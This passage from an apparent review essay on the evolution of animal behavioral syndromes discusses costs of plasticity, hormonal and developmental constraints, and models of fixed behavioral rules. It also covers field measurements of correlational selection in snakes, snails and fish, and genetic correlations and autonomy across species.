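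Researchers also disagree about what counts as a cost of plasticity. De Lisle and Rowe, following DeWitt and colleagues, include the effort of gathering information, while Murren and colleagues put it with the costs of the trait. This matters for behavior because watching, listening and exploring may account for most of the cost of being flexible. In addition, most of the species in the meta-analysis were plants. Murren and colleagues expect costs of plasticity to be negligible in most organisms, but they make an exception for large brains and suggest that learning may be inherently costly. The tests that found little cost therefore provide the least evidence about the kind of plasticity that matters for behavioral syndromes.

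Plasticity can also disappear when maintaining it does not reduce fitness. Murren and colleagues describe an experiment on a soil bacterium that forms tough spores when food runs short. Researchers kept five populations for 6,000 generations in conditions where forming spores brought no benefit, and all five lost the ability. In four populations, the researchers detected no loss of fitness from keeping the ability. Harmful mutations had accumulated in genes that selection no longer protected. Murren and colleagues think that such weak or intermittent selection probably restricts plasticity more than any reduction in fitness from maintaining it. So an animal may lack a suitable response to a situation because its ancestors seldom encountered it.

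### One hormone, many tissues

Hormones are the mechanism biologists most often suggest for linking behaviors. Testosterone travels in the blood to tissues throughout the body and acts on cells with receptors that bind it. In birds, it affects song, aggression, parental care, metabolism, fat storage and the timing of molt. A male whose testosterone rises because he needs to hold a territory may therefore also become a worse father.

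Male dark-eyed juncos, small North American sparrows, partly avoid this problem through timing. Their testosterone rises in early spring, stays high while they claim territories and find mates, and falls later in the breeding season. Ketterson, Nolan and colleagues (1992), in *Testosterone and Avian Life Histories*, tested what would happen if it did not fall. While females in a Virginia population were incubating, the researchers placed small tubes of testosterone under the skin of the females' mates. Control males received empty tubes, and in the main years of the study the researchers assigned males to the two groups by coin toss. Testosterone averaged 6.4 nanograms per milliliter of blood in the treated males, which matched the natural peak of early spring, and 2.1 in the controls.

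Observers who did not know which males had received the hormone then watched 52 nests. Treated males sang more and did less of the feeding. The evidence on song was weaker, because the difference was clearly significant in only one of three stages of the nestling period. Ketterson and colleagues did not measure fighting, so the experiment shows a link between song and care, while the evidence linking aggression to care comes from work with other birds.

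If singing more makes a junco feed his young less, his reproduction should suffer. Ketterson and colleagues compared nine likely indicators of fitness, including the growth of nestlings, the condition of the female, the time before she nested again and the survival of the adults. They found no statistically significant difference in any, though the treated males did slightly worse in most. Some of the tests were too small to detect modest effects. The researchers also took the young from the nest at ten days old, to imitate a predator, so they could not see what happened to the young after leaving it. They had reason to expect harm at that stage, because in their earlier work, young whose fathers they had removed survived considerably less well after leaving the nest.

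Using nine seasons of data, Reed, Clark and colleagues (2006) found in *Physiological Effects on Demography* that treated males died sooner but fathered more young with other males' partners. The second effect outweighed the first, so treated males had higher overall fitness than controls. However, their offspring were smaller, and smaller offspring were less likely to survive after leaving the nest.

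If extra testosterone raises a male's fitness, selection should already have produced males like the treated ones. Reed and colleagues suggest that the natural level may be constrained, or that harm to mates and offspring might stop such males from becoming common. Selection on females could also keep male testosterone down. *Testosterone Affects Neural Gene Expression Differently in Male and Female Juncos* reports that females given testosterone had lower fitness than untreated ones. If the same genes raise the hormone in both sexes, they would increase sons' fitness but reduce daughters'. This would constrain the population's evolution even if every male could adjust his own testosterone from week to week.

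Testosterone implants show that one hormone can change several behaviors at once, but not that ordinary differences between males arise this way. *Parental care, loss of paternity and circulating levels of testosterone and corticosterone* found that male black redstarts with naturally higher testosterone fed their young as often as other males. It cites similar results for starlings, barn swallows, cardinals and juncos, and notes that implants may produce unnaturally high doses, especially in the first few days. In juncos, however, feeding is related to how far a male's testosterone rises after an injection of the brain hormone that triggers its release. A single blood sample may be a poor guide to how much testosterone a bird can produce when it needs to.

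Traits that depend on the same hormone can also evolve separately, because a cell with fewer receptors responds less to the same amount of it. If the brain circuits that control feeding of the young lost their receptors while those that control song kept theirs, a male could sing all summer and still feed his young well. In *Adaptation, Exaptation, and Constraint*, Ketterson and Nolan (1999) distinguish this kind of change, which can alter one trait alone, from a change in the level of a hormone in the blood, which can affect every trait that depends on it.

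Differences between species suggest that tissues do change in this way. Rosvall (2013), in *Life History Trade-Offs and Behavioral Sensitivity to Testosterone*, describes the links between testosterone, aggression and parental care as remarkably mixed. Earlier explanations proposed that selection makes males' behavior insensitive to testosterone where the young cannot survive without a father's care or where the breeding season is very short. If so, a shared hormone is a weaker constraint over many generations than implant experiments suggest, because those experiments raise the hormone in birds whose receptors have had no time to evolve.

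### Duckworth's argument from development

Duckworth proposes that behavior is inflexible by default, because it depends on physical structures that take a lot of time and resources to rebuild. New nerve cells and connections in an adult brain take from several weeks to many months to form, and a songbird's testes or ovaries can take weeks or months to mature before breeding. Most models of animal personality instead assume that behavior could be fully flexible and look for a reason why selection made it consistent, which Duckworth argues is the wrong question.

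The parts of a hormonal system also have to work together. Changing the amount of a hormone may achieve little, or do harm, unless the number of receptors and the proteins that carry the hormone change too. Selection can therefore preserve a combination of these parts because they work well together, whatever the animal's environment.

On this view, correlations between behaviors develop around traits that individuals cannot easily change. A male bird that cannot become much less aggressive while breeding may do best by claiming a nest site that others want, where aggression is useful, and adopting other habits that suit that site. A male stuck at a low level of aggression may do best with different habits. Selection favors these combinations, but only because neither male can change his aggression much. Duckworth thus attributes the consistency of individuals to constraint and the correlations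 between their traits to selection.

Duckworth answers the objection that behavior can change in seconds by distinguishing whether an animal reacts from how strongly it reacts. A bird may attack an intruder and then quickly go back to feeding. But if two males both attack only when an intruder appears, one may still attack more fiercely every time, and this lasting difference needs explaining.

The same reasoning counts against testosterone as the main source of such differences. Hormone levels in the blood can change quickly, so by themselves they are unlikely to keep one bird more aggressive than its neighbor for years. Duckworth suspects that differences in circulating hormones are more often a result of personality than its cause. Early development is a more likely source. For instance, hormones in egg yolk can affect how a bird behaves as an adult.

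Duckworth's argument is more convincing for differences that last a season or longer than for carryover between situations minutes apart. If an animal becomes much less active as soon as it smells a predator, its nervous system can clearly act fast enough, so the slow growth of tissue does not explain why it keeps moving at all. The argument is also hard to test by comparing populations, because both it and the adaptive account predict that correlations will vary with local conditions, as they do in sticklebacks. Finding the same slow mechanism behind the same trait in distantly related species would better distinguish the two accounts. Differences in aggression are linked to the brain chemical serotonin in animals as different as crayfish, foxes and humans, though Duckworth thinks too little is known to say whether such links are general.

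### When a fixed rule beats a flexible one

An animal may also be inflexible because flexibility would leave it worse off. McElreath and Strimling (2006) show this in *How noisy information and individual asymmetries can make 'personality' an adaptation*, using a model of an animal that can feed where a predator is sometimes present. The animal gets a cue, such as a smell or a shadow, that is sometimes wrong. It can follow one of three rules: never feed there, always feed there, or feed only when the cue indicates safety.

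The best rule depends on five quantities. Let *p* be the chance that a predator is present, *f* the chance that the cue is wrong, *F* the benefit of a meal, *w* the animal's fitness if it stays away and survives, and *E* its chance of escaping if it feeds while the predator is there. McElreath and Strimling's conditions can be rearranged as follows. Never feeding beats following the cue when

*p* × *f* × (1 − *E*) × *w* > (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) × *F*.

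The left side is the expected loss from trusting a false signal of safety, and the right side is the expected gain from meals taken when the cue is correct. Always feeding beats following the cue when

(1 − *p*) × *f* × *F* > *p* × (1 − *f*) × (1 − *E*) × *w*.

Here the left side is the value of the meals that an animal that follows the cue would lose by responding to false alarms, and the right side is the harm it would avoid by responding to true ones.

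The following numbers are an illustration, not data. Let a predator be present half the time, let *w* be 10 and let a meal add 2. A small animal that feeds in front of the predator escapes 20 percent of the time, and a large one 90 percent of the time. The expected fitness under each rule is then:

| Animal and cue | Never feeds there | Follows the cue | Always feeds there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, cue right 90% of the time | 10 | **10.5** | 7 |
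| Small, cue right 60% of the time | **10** | 9 | 7 |
| Large, cue right 90% of the time | 10 | **10.85** | 10.5 |
| Large, cue right 60% of the time | 10 | 10.4 | **10.5** |

Both animals do best by following the accurate cue. With the poor cue, the small animal should always stay away and the large one should always feed. The poor cue is right more often than a coin toss, but not often enough to change either animal's best choice. When it indicates safety, there is a 40 percent chance that a predator is there, which is too great a risk for the small animal. When it indicates danger, there is a 40 percent chance that the place is safe, and the large animal has so little to fear that the meal is worth the risk.

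An observer who knew where the predator was would see large animals feeding and small ones hiding whether or not it was there, so behavior in the two contexts would be correlated across individuals. Over all the occasions on which a large animal has to choose, no other rule in the model would serve it better than always feeding, even though one that gets eaten while feeding in plain view of a predator seems to have carried its boldness into the wrong situation.

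Differences in age, energy reserves, experience or immune condition could have the same effect as differences in size. McElreath and Strimling also consider animals that differ in how well they read the cue. Those that read it accurately respond to it, while the rest may behave the same way whatever the cue. The situation need not involve predators. For example, McElreath and Strimling point out that an animal cannot always tell whether another member of its species means to mate with it or eat it.

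The model allows only all-or-nothing choices, but the same logic applies to behavior that varies by degrees. In Tufto's 2000 model, an animal with imperfect information does best by leaning toward the behavior that is best on average. The degree to which it tracks its surroundings is at most the squared correlation between the cue and the ideal behavior. If that correlation is 0.5, the animal should on average shift only a quarter as far as it would with full information. Animals with a behavioral syndrome often behave this way, adjusting in the right direction but falling well short of the ideal.

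An animal can also benefit from a fixed habit because other animals are flexible. If most birds in an area track which of two feeding places has more food, they will crowd into it. A bird that always visits the same place may then find about as much food without the effort of comparing the two. Flexibility becomes less valuable as it becomes more common, so flexible and inflexible birds can coexist.

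McElreath and Strimling present their model as a proof that the idea is logically consistent, and say it is hard to know how many real syndromes it explains. The model covers one behavior in two contexts, so it does not explain why the boldest sticklebacks near a predator are also the most aggressive toward rivals. It also requires individuals to differ in some way that affects their payoffs. Where no difference is apparent, McElreath and Strimling suggest that a hidden one may exist, which is reasonable but makes the model difficult to refute. Finally, the model assumes that the animal could follow the cue if doing so were beneficial, which Duckworth disputes.

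### Why inflexibility alone does not favor the constraint account

Noisy cues limit plasticity in DeWitt, Sih and Wilson's sense, but the fixed habits these cues produce are adaptations. An animal's failure to adjust is therefore not enough to favor the constraint account. Behavior is constrained only if another behavior would be better, given what the animal can know, and something in the animal's body or genes prevents it. Researchers who can see the predator, the prey and the mate all at once may easily overestimate what the animal can know.

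Researchers can investigate this by making the cue clearer. If previously inflexible animals begin to adjust their behavior, they had the ability all along. If they do not, they may be unable to adjust, or they may have inherited a fixed rule from ancestors for whom the cue was never reliable. Researchers would then need to find or create more flexible individuals and compare their fitness in natural conditions, much as the junco experiments did for males with high testosterone.

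Researchers can also look for animals of the same species that do adjust their behavior. Hernández Duran, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond spider personality*, describe a spider, *Anelosimus studiosus*, in which females without a brood are shy by day and bold at night, while females with a brood are bold at all hours. The species can therefore change its boldness between day and night. Brooding might remove that ability, but constant boldness may also suit a female that has young to protect and feed. Tests of brooding females alone would make boldness look like a fixed trait. *Context-dependent trait covariances* accordingly recommends measuring several behaviors in the same individuals under different conditions to see whether the correlations between behaviors change too.

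## When does selection favor particular combinations of behaviors?

The adaptive account of behavioral syndromes requires correlational selection, in which the benefit of one behavior depends on another. For example, boldness must benefit aggressive animals more than peaceful ones. An unreliable cue can make a single fixed behavior an animal's best option, but it does not explain why that behavior should occur with another. Biologists can measure correlational selection in the wild, though few have.

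### The cross-product term

Lande and Arnold published the standard method in 1983. Researchers score two traits in a large number of animals, record how well each animal survives or reproduces, and fit the equation

*w* = *a* + *b*₁*z*₁ + *b*₂*z*₂ + *q*₁*z*₁² + *q*₂*z*₂² + *γz*₁*z*₂ + error.

Relative fitness, *w*, is an animal's fitness divided by the population's average. Each *z* is a trait, measured in standard deviations from the population's mean. The coefficients *b*₁ and *b*₂ show whether selection favors higher or lower values of each trait, while *q*₁ and *q*₂ show whether it favors average or extreme values. The coefficient of the two traits' product, *γ*, measures correlational selection. A positive *γ* means that selection favors animals that are high in both traits or low in both, while a negative *γ* means that it favors animals that are high in one and low in the other.

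If an animal's fitness is *w* = 1 + 0.2 × (boldness) × (aggression), and each trait is scored as either +1 or −1, then bold, aggressive animals and shy, peaceful ones have a fitness of 1.2. Bold, peaceful animals and shy, aggressive ones have a fitness of 0.8. If the four kinds are equally common, bold and shy animals both average 1.0, as do aggressive and peaceful ones. Researchers who studied either trait alone would conclude that it had no effect on fitness.

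Few field studies report *γ*, mainly because estimating it takes so many animals. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a *γ* of 0.2, researchers need about 200 animals if half survive and about 1,100 if 15 percent survive. Adding traits makes estimation harder, because a regression on two traits has five selection coefficients and a regression on six has 27.

### From selection to a genetic correlation

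In the same example, one round of selection is enough to create a correlation where there was none:

| Kind of animal | Share before selection | Relative fitness | Share after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold, aggressive | 25% | 1.2 | 30% |
| Bold, peaceful | 25% | 0.8 | 20% |
| Shy, aggressive | 25% | 0.8 | 20% |
| Shy, peaceful | 25% | 1.2 | 30% |

Suppose that boldness and aggression each depend entirely on one gene, that the two genes are on different chromosomes, and that each animal carries a single copy of each. If one round of selection raises the correlation between the traits from 0 to 0.2, the survivors tend to carry the bold and aggressive variants together, an association called linkage disequilibrium. Random mating halves the correlation to 0.1 in their offspring, and the next round of selection raises it again. After several generations, the correlation settles at about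 0.19 among newborns and 0.37 among survivors.

Behavior is much less heritable than this, which weakens the effect considerably. Brodie (1992), in *Correlational Selection for Color Pattern and Antipredator Behavior in the Garter Snake*, gives the change in the heritable covariance *C* within one generation as

change in *C* = *γ* × (*C*² + *V*₁*V*₂),

where *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the heritable variances of the two traits. If each trait has a total variance of 1, of which 0.35 is heritable, and *γ* is again 0.2, the genetic correlation among newborns settles at only about 0.07. A strong genetic correlation between two such behaviors would therefore need much stronger selection, genes that lie close together, or pleiotropy. Correlational selection can itself supply the pleiotropy, by favoring new mutations that push both traits in the right directions.

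Correlational selection also tends to eliminate the variation it acts on. Suppose that bold animals reach 60 percent of the example population. Aggressive animals now have an average fitness of 1.04 and peaceful ones 0.96, because an aggressive animal is more likely to be bold than shy. Aggression spreads, which makes boldness still more beneficial. Eventually nearly every animal is both bold and aggressive, and no correlation remains because the animals no longer differ. Brodie suggests that a population could avoid this outcome if rare combinations had an advantage. An adaptive explanation of a syndrome therefore has to account for why both successful combinations persist, as well as why the mismatched ones fail.

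### Stripes and escape in garter snakes

Brodie's study is the clearest field measurement of correlational selection involving an animal's behavior, although only one of the two traits was a behavior and the other was color pattern. Within one population of the garter snake *Thamnophis ordinoides*, some snakes have three bright stripes while others are spotted or plain. A fleeing snake can crawl straight ahead or make reversals, abrupt changes of direction that may let it rely on camouflage afterward.

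Between 1987 and 1989, 126 female snakes from a clearing in western Oregon gave birth to 646 young in the laboratory. Brodie scored how striped each newborn was and tested its speed, the distance it fled and the number of reversals it made. He marked the young by making small clips in their belly scales and released them in the clearing within two weeks of birth. He searched on 89 days over three years and recaptured 101 of them.

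None of the four traits predicted survival by itself, but the product of stripedness and reversals did (*γ* = −0.268, SE = 0.097). Based on that term alone, a snake one standard deviation above average in stripedness and one below average in reversals had about a 20 percent chance of being found again, compared with about 11 percent for a snake one standard deviation above average in both.

A likely reason is an optical illusion. Stripes along the body make it hard to see how fast a snake is moving, or even that it is moving, so a striped snake does well to flee in a straight line. Spots give a predator's eye fixed points to follow, so a spotted snake may do better to dodge and then keep still. The illusion would work only against predators that hunt by sight, probably birds such as jays, robins and crows. Brodie only once saw a bird take a young snake from the clearing, so the illusion remains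 an inference. The same pairing of pattern and behavior appears across North American snake species, which makes coincidence less likely.

The statistical support for the *γ* estimate is moderate. The estimate was significant in the ordinary regression after Brodie corrected for testing 14 coefficients. In a logistic regression, which suits survival data better, it was significant before the correction but not after (*P* = 0.15). Some snakes that Brodie failed to recapture may also have been alive. Emigration probably doesn't explain the missing snakes, since repeated searches of nearby clearings found no marked ones.

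The snakes also had a negative genetic correlation between stripedness and reversals, the direction selection favored. The adaptive account predicts this match between present selection and existing genetic correlation. Brodie thinks selection probably created the correlation, but he could not rule out other causes, such as the pleiotropic effects of new mutations.

### Exploration and risk taking in a marine snail

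The best recent measurement for two behaviors comes from the wavy turban snail, which lives on reefs off California and Mexico. Nguyen and Johnson (2025), in *Personality variation in a marine snail and heterogeneous selection in natural populations*, tested 1,312 snails three times each. They measured exploration as the distance a snail crawled in ten minutes in an unfamiliar tank. They measured risk taking by prodding the snail until it shut itself in its shell, then timing how long it took to put out a tentacle. Both behaviors were moderately repeatable (about 0.3), and their between-individual correlation was 0.42.

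Nguyen and Johnson then released the snails on four reefs, two on the mainland coast and two at Santa Catalina Island, and searched for them every month. They used growth and survival to estimate the body mass that snails of each behavioral type would produce in 180 days. Body mass is a reasonable stand-in for fitness in this species because larger snails produce more eggs or sperm.

*γ* was 0.171 (SE 0.032) for the two island reefs combined, where snails that were high in both behaviors or low in both tended to do better than mismatched ones. On the mainland reefs, *γ* was −0.029, which is indistinguishable from zero. If selection maintained the syndrome separately in each region, the two behaviors should have been more strongly correlated among island snails, but the correlation was 0.38 there and 0.37 among mainland snails.

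A shared mechanism would explain why the correlation is the same in both regions, but the result does not establish one. The credible intervals were wide, running from about 0.2 to more than 0.5 in both regions, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Young snails also drift in the sea for several days before they settle, so the snails on one reef may descend from parents that lived under different selection several kilometers away. Nguyen and Johnson also suspect that two reefs were too few to represent a region. Selection varied considerably even between neighboring reefs. Snails that explored little and took few risks did well on one island reef and badly on the other.

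The snail study shows that correlational selection on two behaviors can be about as strong as Brodie found in snakes. It also shows that a syndrome can be just as strong where biologists find no such selection. A syndrome is therefore poor evidence that selection currently favors it.

### Sticklebacks and their predators

Three-spined sticklebacks are the usual example of a syndrome that selection by predators might have produced. In the population comparisons by Bell and by Dingemanse and others, correlations were stronger where predators were a threat, but neither study measured the survival of fish with different combinations of behavior, so correlational selection is an inference from the pattern. According to Smith and Blumstein (2012), Bell and Stamps found in 2004 that fish from a population with a history of strong predation changed their behavior as they grew, but the correlations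 between behaviors stayed the same.

In 2007, Bell and Sih reported a more direct test, in which they exposed sticklebacks to predation by trout. Boldness and aggression were uncorrelated before the exposure but correlated afterward. This result is often cited as evidence that predators create the syndrome, but predators could have done so in two different ways.

Trout might have eaten more of the mismatched fish, which would be correlational selection. If there were 100 sticklebacks, 25 of each kind in the table above, and trout ate 15 of each mismatched kind but only 5 of each matched kind, boldness and aggression would have a correlation of 0.33 among the 60 survivors, although no fish had changed its behavior. Alternatively, the trout might have eaten fish at random and frightened the survivors. If shy survivors became less aggressive while bold ones stayed as aggressive as before, the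 same correlation would appear without correlational selection.

Researchers can distinguish selective killing from changes in individual behavior by testing marked fish before and after exposure to trout. If selective killing produced the correlation, the survivors' earlier scores will already be correlated. If the fish changed, those scores will show little or no correlation. Both processes appear to have contributed in Bell and Sih's experiment. Dingemanse, Barber and Dochtermann (2020) report in *Non-consumptive effects of predation* that fish under risk became less aggressive on average but no less bold, and that they changed rank much more in aggression than in boldness. The experiment thus shows that predators can produce the syndrome within one generation, but the size of the final correlation does not measure how strongly selection favored the combination.

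The distinction also matters for single behaviors. *Age-related changes and selective disappearance shape variation in bold-shy continuum in guppies* reports that bolder guppies tended to die sooner, while genotypes ranked nearly the same in boldness at different ages. When bolder fish die sooner, a population will become shyer on average as it ages, even if no individual fish changes.

Dingemanse and colleagues tested whether fear of predators, without any killing, would strengthen genetic correlations between behaviors. They bred 84 families of sticklebacks from two Welsh populations, one that lived with predatory fish and one that did not, and divided each brood between a high-risk and a low-risk tank. Fish in the high-risk tanks regularly saw a live perch, smelled perch in the water and fled from a model perch. Those in the low-risk tanks had a stone, plain water and a metal rod instead.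 They then tested about 1,000 young fish for exploration, willingness to inspect a perch, and solitariness.

Families responded differently to the threat, so a family's behavior under low risk only partly predicted its behavior under high risk. But the genetic correlations between behaviors were no stronger under high risk than under low risk in either population. The stronger correlations in wild sticklebacks may therefore come from differences in what individual fish experience, or from selection on differences that they do not inherit. Neither would constrain the population's evolution. The experiment did not measure aggression, however, so it does not directly contradict the trout result.

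In another experiment, *An experimental test of the effect of predation upon behaviour* (Miller, 2016), hybrid sticklebacks were exposed to trout predation for two generations. The hybrids came from crossing a form that feeds near the bottom of lakes with one that feeds in open water. Such crosses produce combinations of traits that are normally missing in the wild, so trout could remove fish with mismatched traits. Trout had little effect on where the sticklebacks swam or how much they shoaled, and they did not strengthen the correlations between behavior and defensive armor. Two generations may be too few to detect weak selection, but the result is evidence against the idea that trout predation readily produces whatever combination of traits looks useful for defense.

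Competition might also favor particular combinations of behaviors. Brook sticklebacks share some lakes with a related species, the ninespine stickleback. *Diversifying and correlational selection on behavior toward conspecific and heterospecific competitors* found that a brook stickleback's sociability toward its own species better predicts its sociability toward ninespines in these lakes than in lakes without ninespines. The paper interprets this as consistent with correlational selection, but it did not directly test whether competition causes selection on behavior.

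### Wild and laboratory fish from the same lagoon

Research on the peacock molly, *Poecilia vivipara*, a close relative of the guppy, shows how much can go wrong when biologists infer selection from comparisons between populations. Sommer‐Trembo, Petry and colleagues (2017) studied females from six Brazilian lagoons that differ in predators, salinity, oxygen and water clarity (*Predation risk and abiotic habitat parameters affect personality traits in extremophile populations*). They measured how soon a fish left a shelter, how much it swam in an open tank and how long it stayed near a shoal. They tested 178 fish beside the lagoons and another 78, from four of the same lagoons, after at least three months in the laboratory.

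In the wild fish, the correlations differed greatly among lagoons. Boldness and activity were positively correlated in three lagoons, while two lagoons showed no significant correlations between any of the behaviors. The number of predators did not explain the pattern. The strongest syndrome, which linked all three behaviors, came from a lagoon with few predators. A researcher who compared only that lagoon with one that had many predators and weak correlations could have concluded that syndromes are stronger where predators are few, the opposite of the usual finding in sticklebacks.

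The laboratory fish had different correlations between behaviors from wild fish of the same lagoon, and the changes followed no clear pattern. The correlations were no weaker overall, even though the laboratory fish had lived without predators for three months. Because the two groups came from the same population, Sommer‐Trembo and colleagues think correlational selection is unlikely to explain the correlations. If captivity can change the correlations this quickly, differences between wild populations could arise in the same way.

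This evidence also has weaknesses. The researchers compared different individuals in the wild and in the laboratory, so they did not see any one fish change. Two of the laboratory groups had only 10 and 11 fish. With ten fish, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.5 in either direction, enough to make a syndrome seem to appear, vanish or reverse.

The wild measurements also had low repeatability, estimated across all the lagoons at zero for activity and 0.13 for boldness. By the formula given earlier, a correlation involving a trait with zero repeatability comes entirely from changes within individuals, so some of the wild "syndromes" may not have been syndromes. Sommer‐Trembo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate correlations between individuals from correlations within them, and they do not rule out correlational selection.

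### A function that sounds right

The adaptive account is appealing for cichlid helpers, which either stay in a group or leave it, because staying and leaving clearly call for different behaviors. But the evidence is limited. Bergmüller and Taborsky found a correlation of 0.71 between exploration and aggressive display in only 12 fish, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

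Bergmüller and Taborsky had also predicted that helpers that dug more would explore less and display less. In the full results, digging was unrelated to either behavior (correlations of −0.02 and −0.07). Digging and display were negatively correlated (−0.69) only when they separately analyzed the tests with a breeding pair present. Helpers digging in return for being allowed to stay in the group would explain this, but that explanation came after the original prediction had failed and needs to be tested on new fish.

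The main correlation could have a less interesting explanation. Bergmüller and Taborsky measured exploration by counting the flowerpot halves a fish visited in 15 minutes, so a generally active fish would score high. Such a fish might also display more often at an intruder, whether or not it would later leave its group. They did not follow the fish to see which would have left, and they did not measure fitness. They instead cite earlier work on the benefits and drawbacks of exploring, helping and defending territory, but studies of each behavior separately cannot establish correlational selection.

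Researchers can also keep a plausible functional explanation after its prediction fails. *Phenotypic and genetic integration of personality and growth under competition* examined male sheepshead swordtails, small freshwater fish that compete for dominance. Earlier studies of other species suggested that bold males would be dominant, and the paper predicted a positive correlation but found a strongly negative one. It acknowledges the failed prediction but argues that such a strong correlation still fits the idea that boldness helps determine competitive ability. That may be true, but the result is weak support for the idea, because a positive correlation would have fit it too.

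To get convincing evidence from the cichlids, researchers would first need to score a larger group of young helpers repeatedly and then follow them in the wild. If the two-careers explanation is right, the exploratory, aggressive fish should leave early and the others should stay. Researchers would then count the lifetime offspring of fish with each of the four combinations. Fish that are exploratory but peaceful, or aggressive but unadventurous, should have the fewest, which would make *γ* positive. The two successful combinations should have similar numbers of offspring, unless something else keeps both in the population, such as an advantage to whichever is rarer.

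Fish with mismatched levels of aggression and exploration may be too rare to study in the wild, and the few that exist may be unusual in other ways, such as being ill. Researchers could create more of them if they can find a treatment that changes a helper's aggression but not its exploration. If the treated fish did worse than both untreated helpers and helpers that were handled the same way but not treated, the combination itself would probably be the reason. To show that selection also produced the syndrome, researchers would need to find a genetic correlation in the same direction and show that it weakens under random mating.

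## How firmly are behaviors tied together genetically?

A genetic correlation can slow a population's evolution greatly, barely affect it or even speed it up, depending on how strong the correlation is and which way selection acts. Biologists calculate the effect with the multivariate breeder's equation, which Lande published in 1979:

response = *G* × selection gradient.

The selection gradient lists the strength of selection acting directly on each trait, and the response lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. The G matrix, *G*, is the table of the traits' heritable variances and covariances. The equation given earlier for boldness is one row of this calculation.

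If aggression and boldness each have a heritable variance of 1, their covariance equals their genetic correlation, *r*, and the two rows are

change in aggression = *s*(aggression) + *r* × *s*(boldness)

change in boldness = *s*(boldness) + *r* × *s*(aggression).

The table gives the change in aggression, then in boldness, for three kinds of selection. The last term in each row is the correlated response.

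| Selection on aggression, boldness | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.4 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5, 0 | +0.5, 0 | +0.5, +0.2 | +0.5, +0.45 |
| +0.5, −0.5 | +0.5, −0.5 | +0.3, −0.3 | +0.05, −0.05 |
| +0.5, +0.5 | +0.5, +0.5 | +0.7, +0.7 | +0.95, +0.95 |

When selection acts on aggression alone and the genetic correlation is 0.4, boldness also rises by 0.2. When selection favors more aggression and less boldness, the correlated responses cancel part of the direct ones. Suppose a population would do best with aggression 3 units higher and boldness 3 units lower, and selection stays constant. It would get there in 6 generations with no genetic correlation, 10 with a correlation of 0.4 and 60 with a correlation of 0.9. If selection favors more of both behaviors, the same correlations speed up evolution.

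Genetic correlations among three or more traits can stop evolution completely, even if none of the correlations is perfect. Suppose feeding, fighting and caring for young compete for an animal's time, so that each pair has a genetic correlation of −0.5. If each behavior has a heritable variance of 1 and selection of +0.5 acts on all three, direct selection raises each behavior by 0.5, but selection on the other two lowers it by 0.25 each, so nothing changes. A breeder could increase any one of these behaviors but not all three at once.

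### Autonomy

Selection often favors a change in one behavior while another is already at its best level. For this situation, *Measuring and comparing evolvability and constraint in multivariate characters* (Hansen and Houle, 2008) defines autonomy as the share of a trait's heritable variation that can respond to selection while other traits are held constant.

For two traits, autonomy follows from the equations above. Suppose selection favors more aggression while boldness is at its best level. Boldness rises at first as a correlated response, and selection begins to push it back. It stops changing once selection on it reaches −*r* × *s*(aggression). Putting that value into the first row gives

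change in aggression = *s*(aggression) × (1 − *r*²),

so autonomy is 1 − *r*². It is 0.84 for a correlation of 0.4, 0.19 for a correlation of 0.9, and zero only if the correlation is perfect. A population with a correlation of 0.9 can therefore still evolve more aggression without more boldness, but at about a fifth of the usual speed.

Hansen and Houle also average autonomy over every direction of selection, including selection on combinations of traits. For two traits with equal variances, this average is √(1 − *r*²), which is 0.92 for a correlation of 0.4 and 0.44 for a correlation of 0.9.

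### The average across species

Dochtermann and Dingemanse used average autonomy to estimate how much genetic correlations between behaviors could constrain evolution. They searched about 900 articles and found 35 usable G matrices, from 15 studies of animals as different as water fleas, burying beetles, dogs and bighorn sheep. Each matrix covered two to six behaviors. Sampling error can make uncorrelated traits look correlated, so they compared each matrix with 1,000 random ones whose true covariances were zero and adjusted its autonomy accordingly. The adjusted autonomy averaged 0.67, with a standard error of 0.08, which they describe as a 33 percent reduction in a population's ability to respond to selection.

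The 33 percent reduction applies when selection also prevents the population from changing in any other direction. Without that restriction, correlations do not slow the average response in the direction of selection, which Hansen and Houle prove depends only on the traits' heritable variances. Correlations speed up evolution in some directions as much as they slow it in others. In the table above, a correlation of 0.4 adds 0.2 to each response when selection favors both behaviors and subtracts 0.2 when it favors one and opposes the other.

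For comparison, Dochtermann and Dingemanse estimated autonomies of 0.87 for body form and 0.82 for life history, which covers traits such as growth and age at maturity. These would be reductions of 13 and 18 percent, so behavior looks more constrained than either. But they calculated these two figures from average correlations in an earlier review, not from G matrices, and this makes autonomy look higher. Suppose two pairs of traits have correlations of 0.1 and 0.9. Their average autonomies are 0.995 and 0.44, with a mean of 0.72, but calculating autonomy from the mean correlation of 0.5 gives 0.87. Given the standard error, the true value for behavior could also be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.85. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that behaviors are more tightly linked than other traits.

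Some behaviors have almost no genetic link to each other. *Evolutionary quantitative genetics of behavioral responses to handling in a wild passerine* (Class, Kluen and Brommer, 2014) examines how aggressively wild blue tits reacted and how fast they breathed when held. Both responses were heritable (0.35 and 0.20), but their genetic correlation was only 0.06. By the formula above, each has an autonomy of more than 0.99 with respect to the other.

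Researchers calculate autonomy from the G matrix alone, without knowing how selection acts on the population, so it measures potential constraint. Dochtermann and Dingemanse cite a 1996 study by Schluter, which found that genetic variation mostly ran in the same direction as current selection. In that case, correlations help a population adapt and hinder it only if selection changes direction.

Autonomy also does not identify the cause of a correlation. An average autonomy of 0.67 between two traits corresponds to a genetic correlation of about 0.74. If that correlation came from linkage disequilibrium between genes on different chromosomes rather than from pleiotropy, one generation of random mating would reduce it to 0.37 and raise autonomy to 0.93. A single measurement of the G matrix cannot distinguish these two causes. *Genetic integration of behavioural and endocrine components of the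 stress response* notes that the matrix can reflect past selection as well as limit future evolution.

### Four populations of field crickets

Royauté and colleagues tried to identify the cause in the field cricket *Gryllus integer*. In the summer of 2017, they collected an average of about 50 females from each of four populations, two in New Mexico, one in Arizona and one in California. The females had already mated in the wild. The researchers raised the females' offspring and bred two more generations, pairing each male at random with several females from his own population. They tested 946 crickets across the three generations.

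The researchers gave each cricket three tests. They shut it in an artificial burrow for two minutes, then opened the burrow and timed how long the cricket took to come out. They filmed it exploring an unfamiliar arena for 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and they kept it for the same time in a dish lined with paper that smelled of leopard geckos, predators whose scent makes these crickets move more. The tests produced seven measures of behavior, which the researchers compared among relatives to estimate a G matrix for each population.

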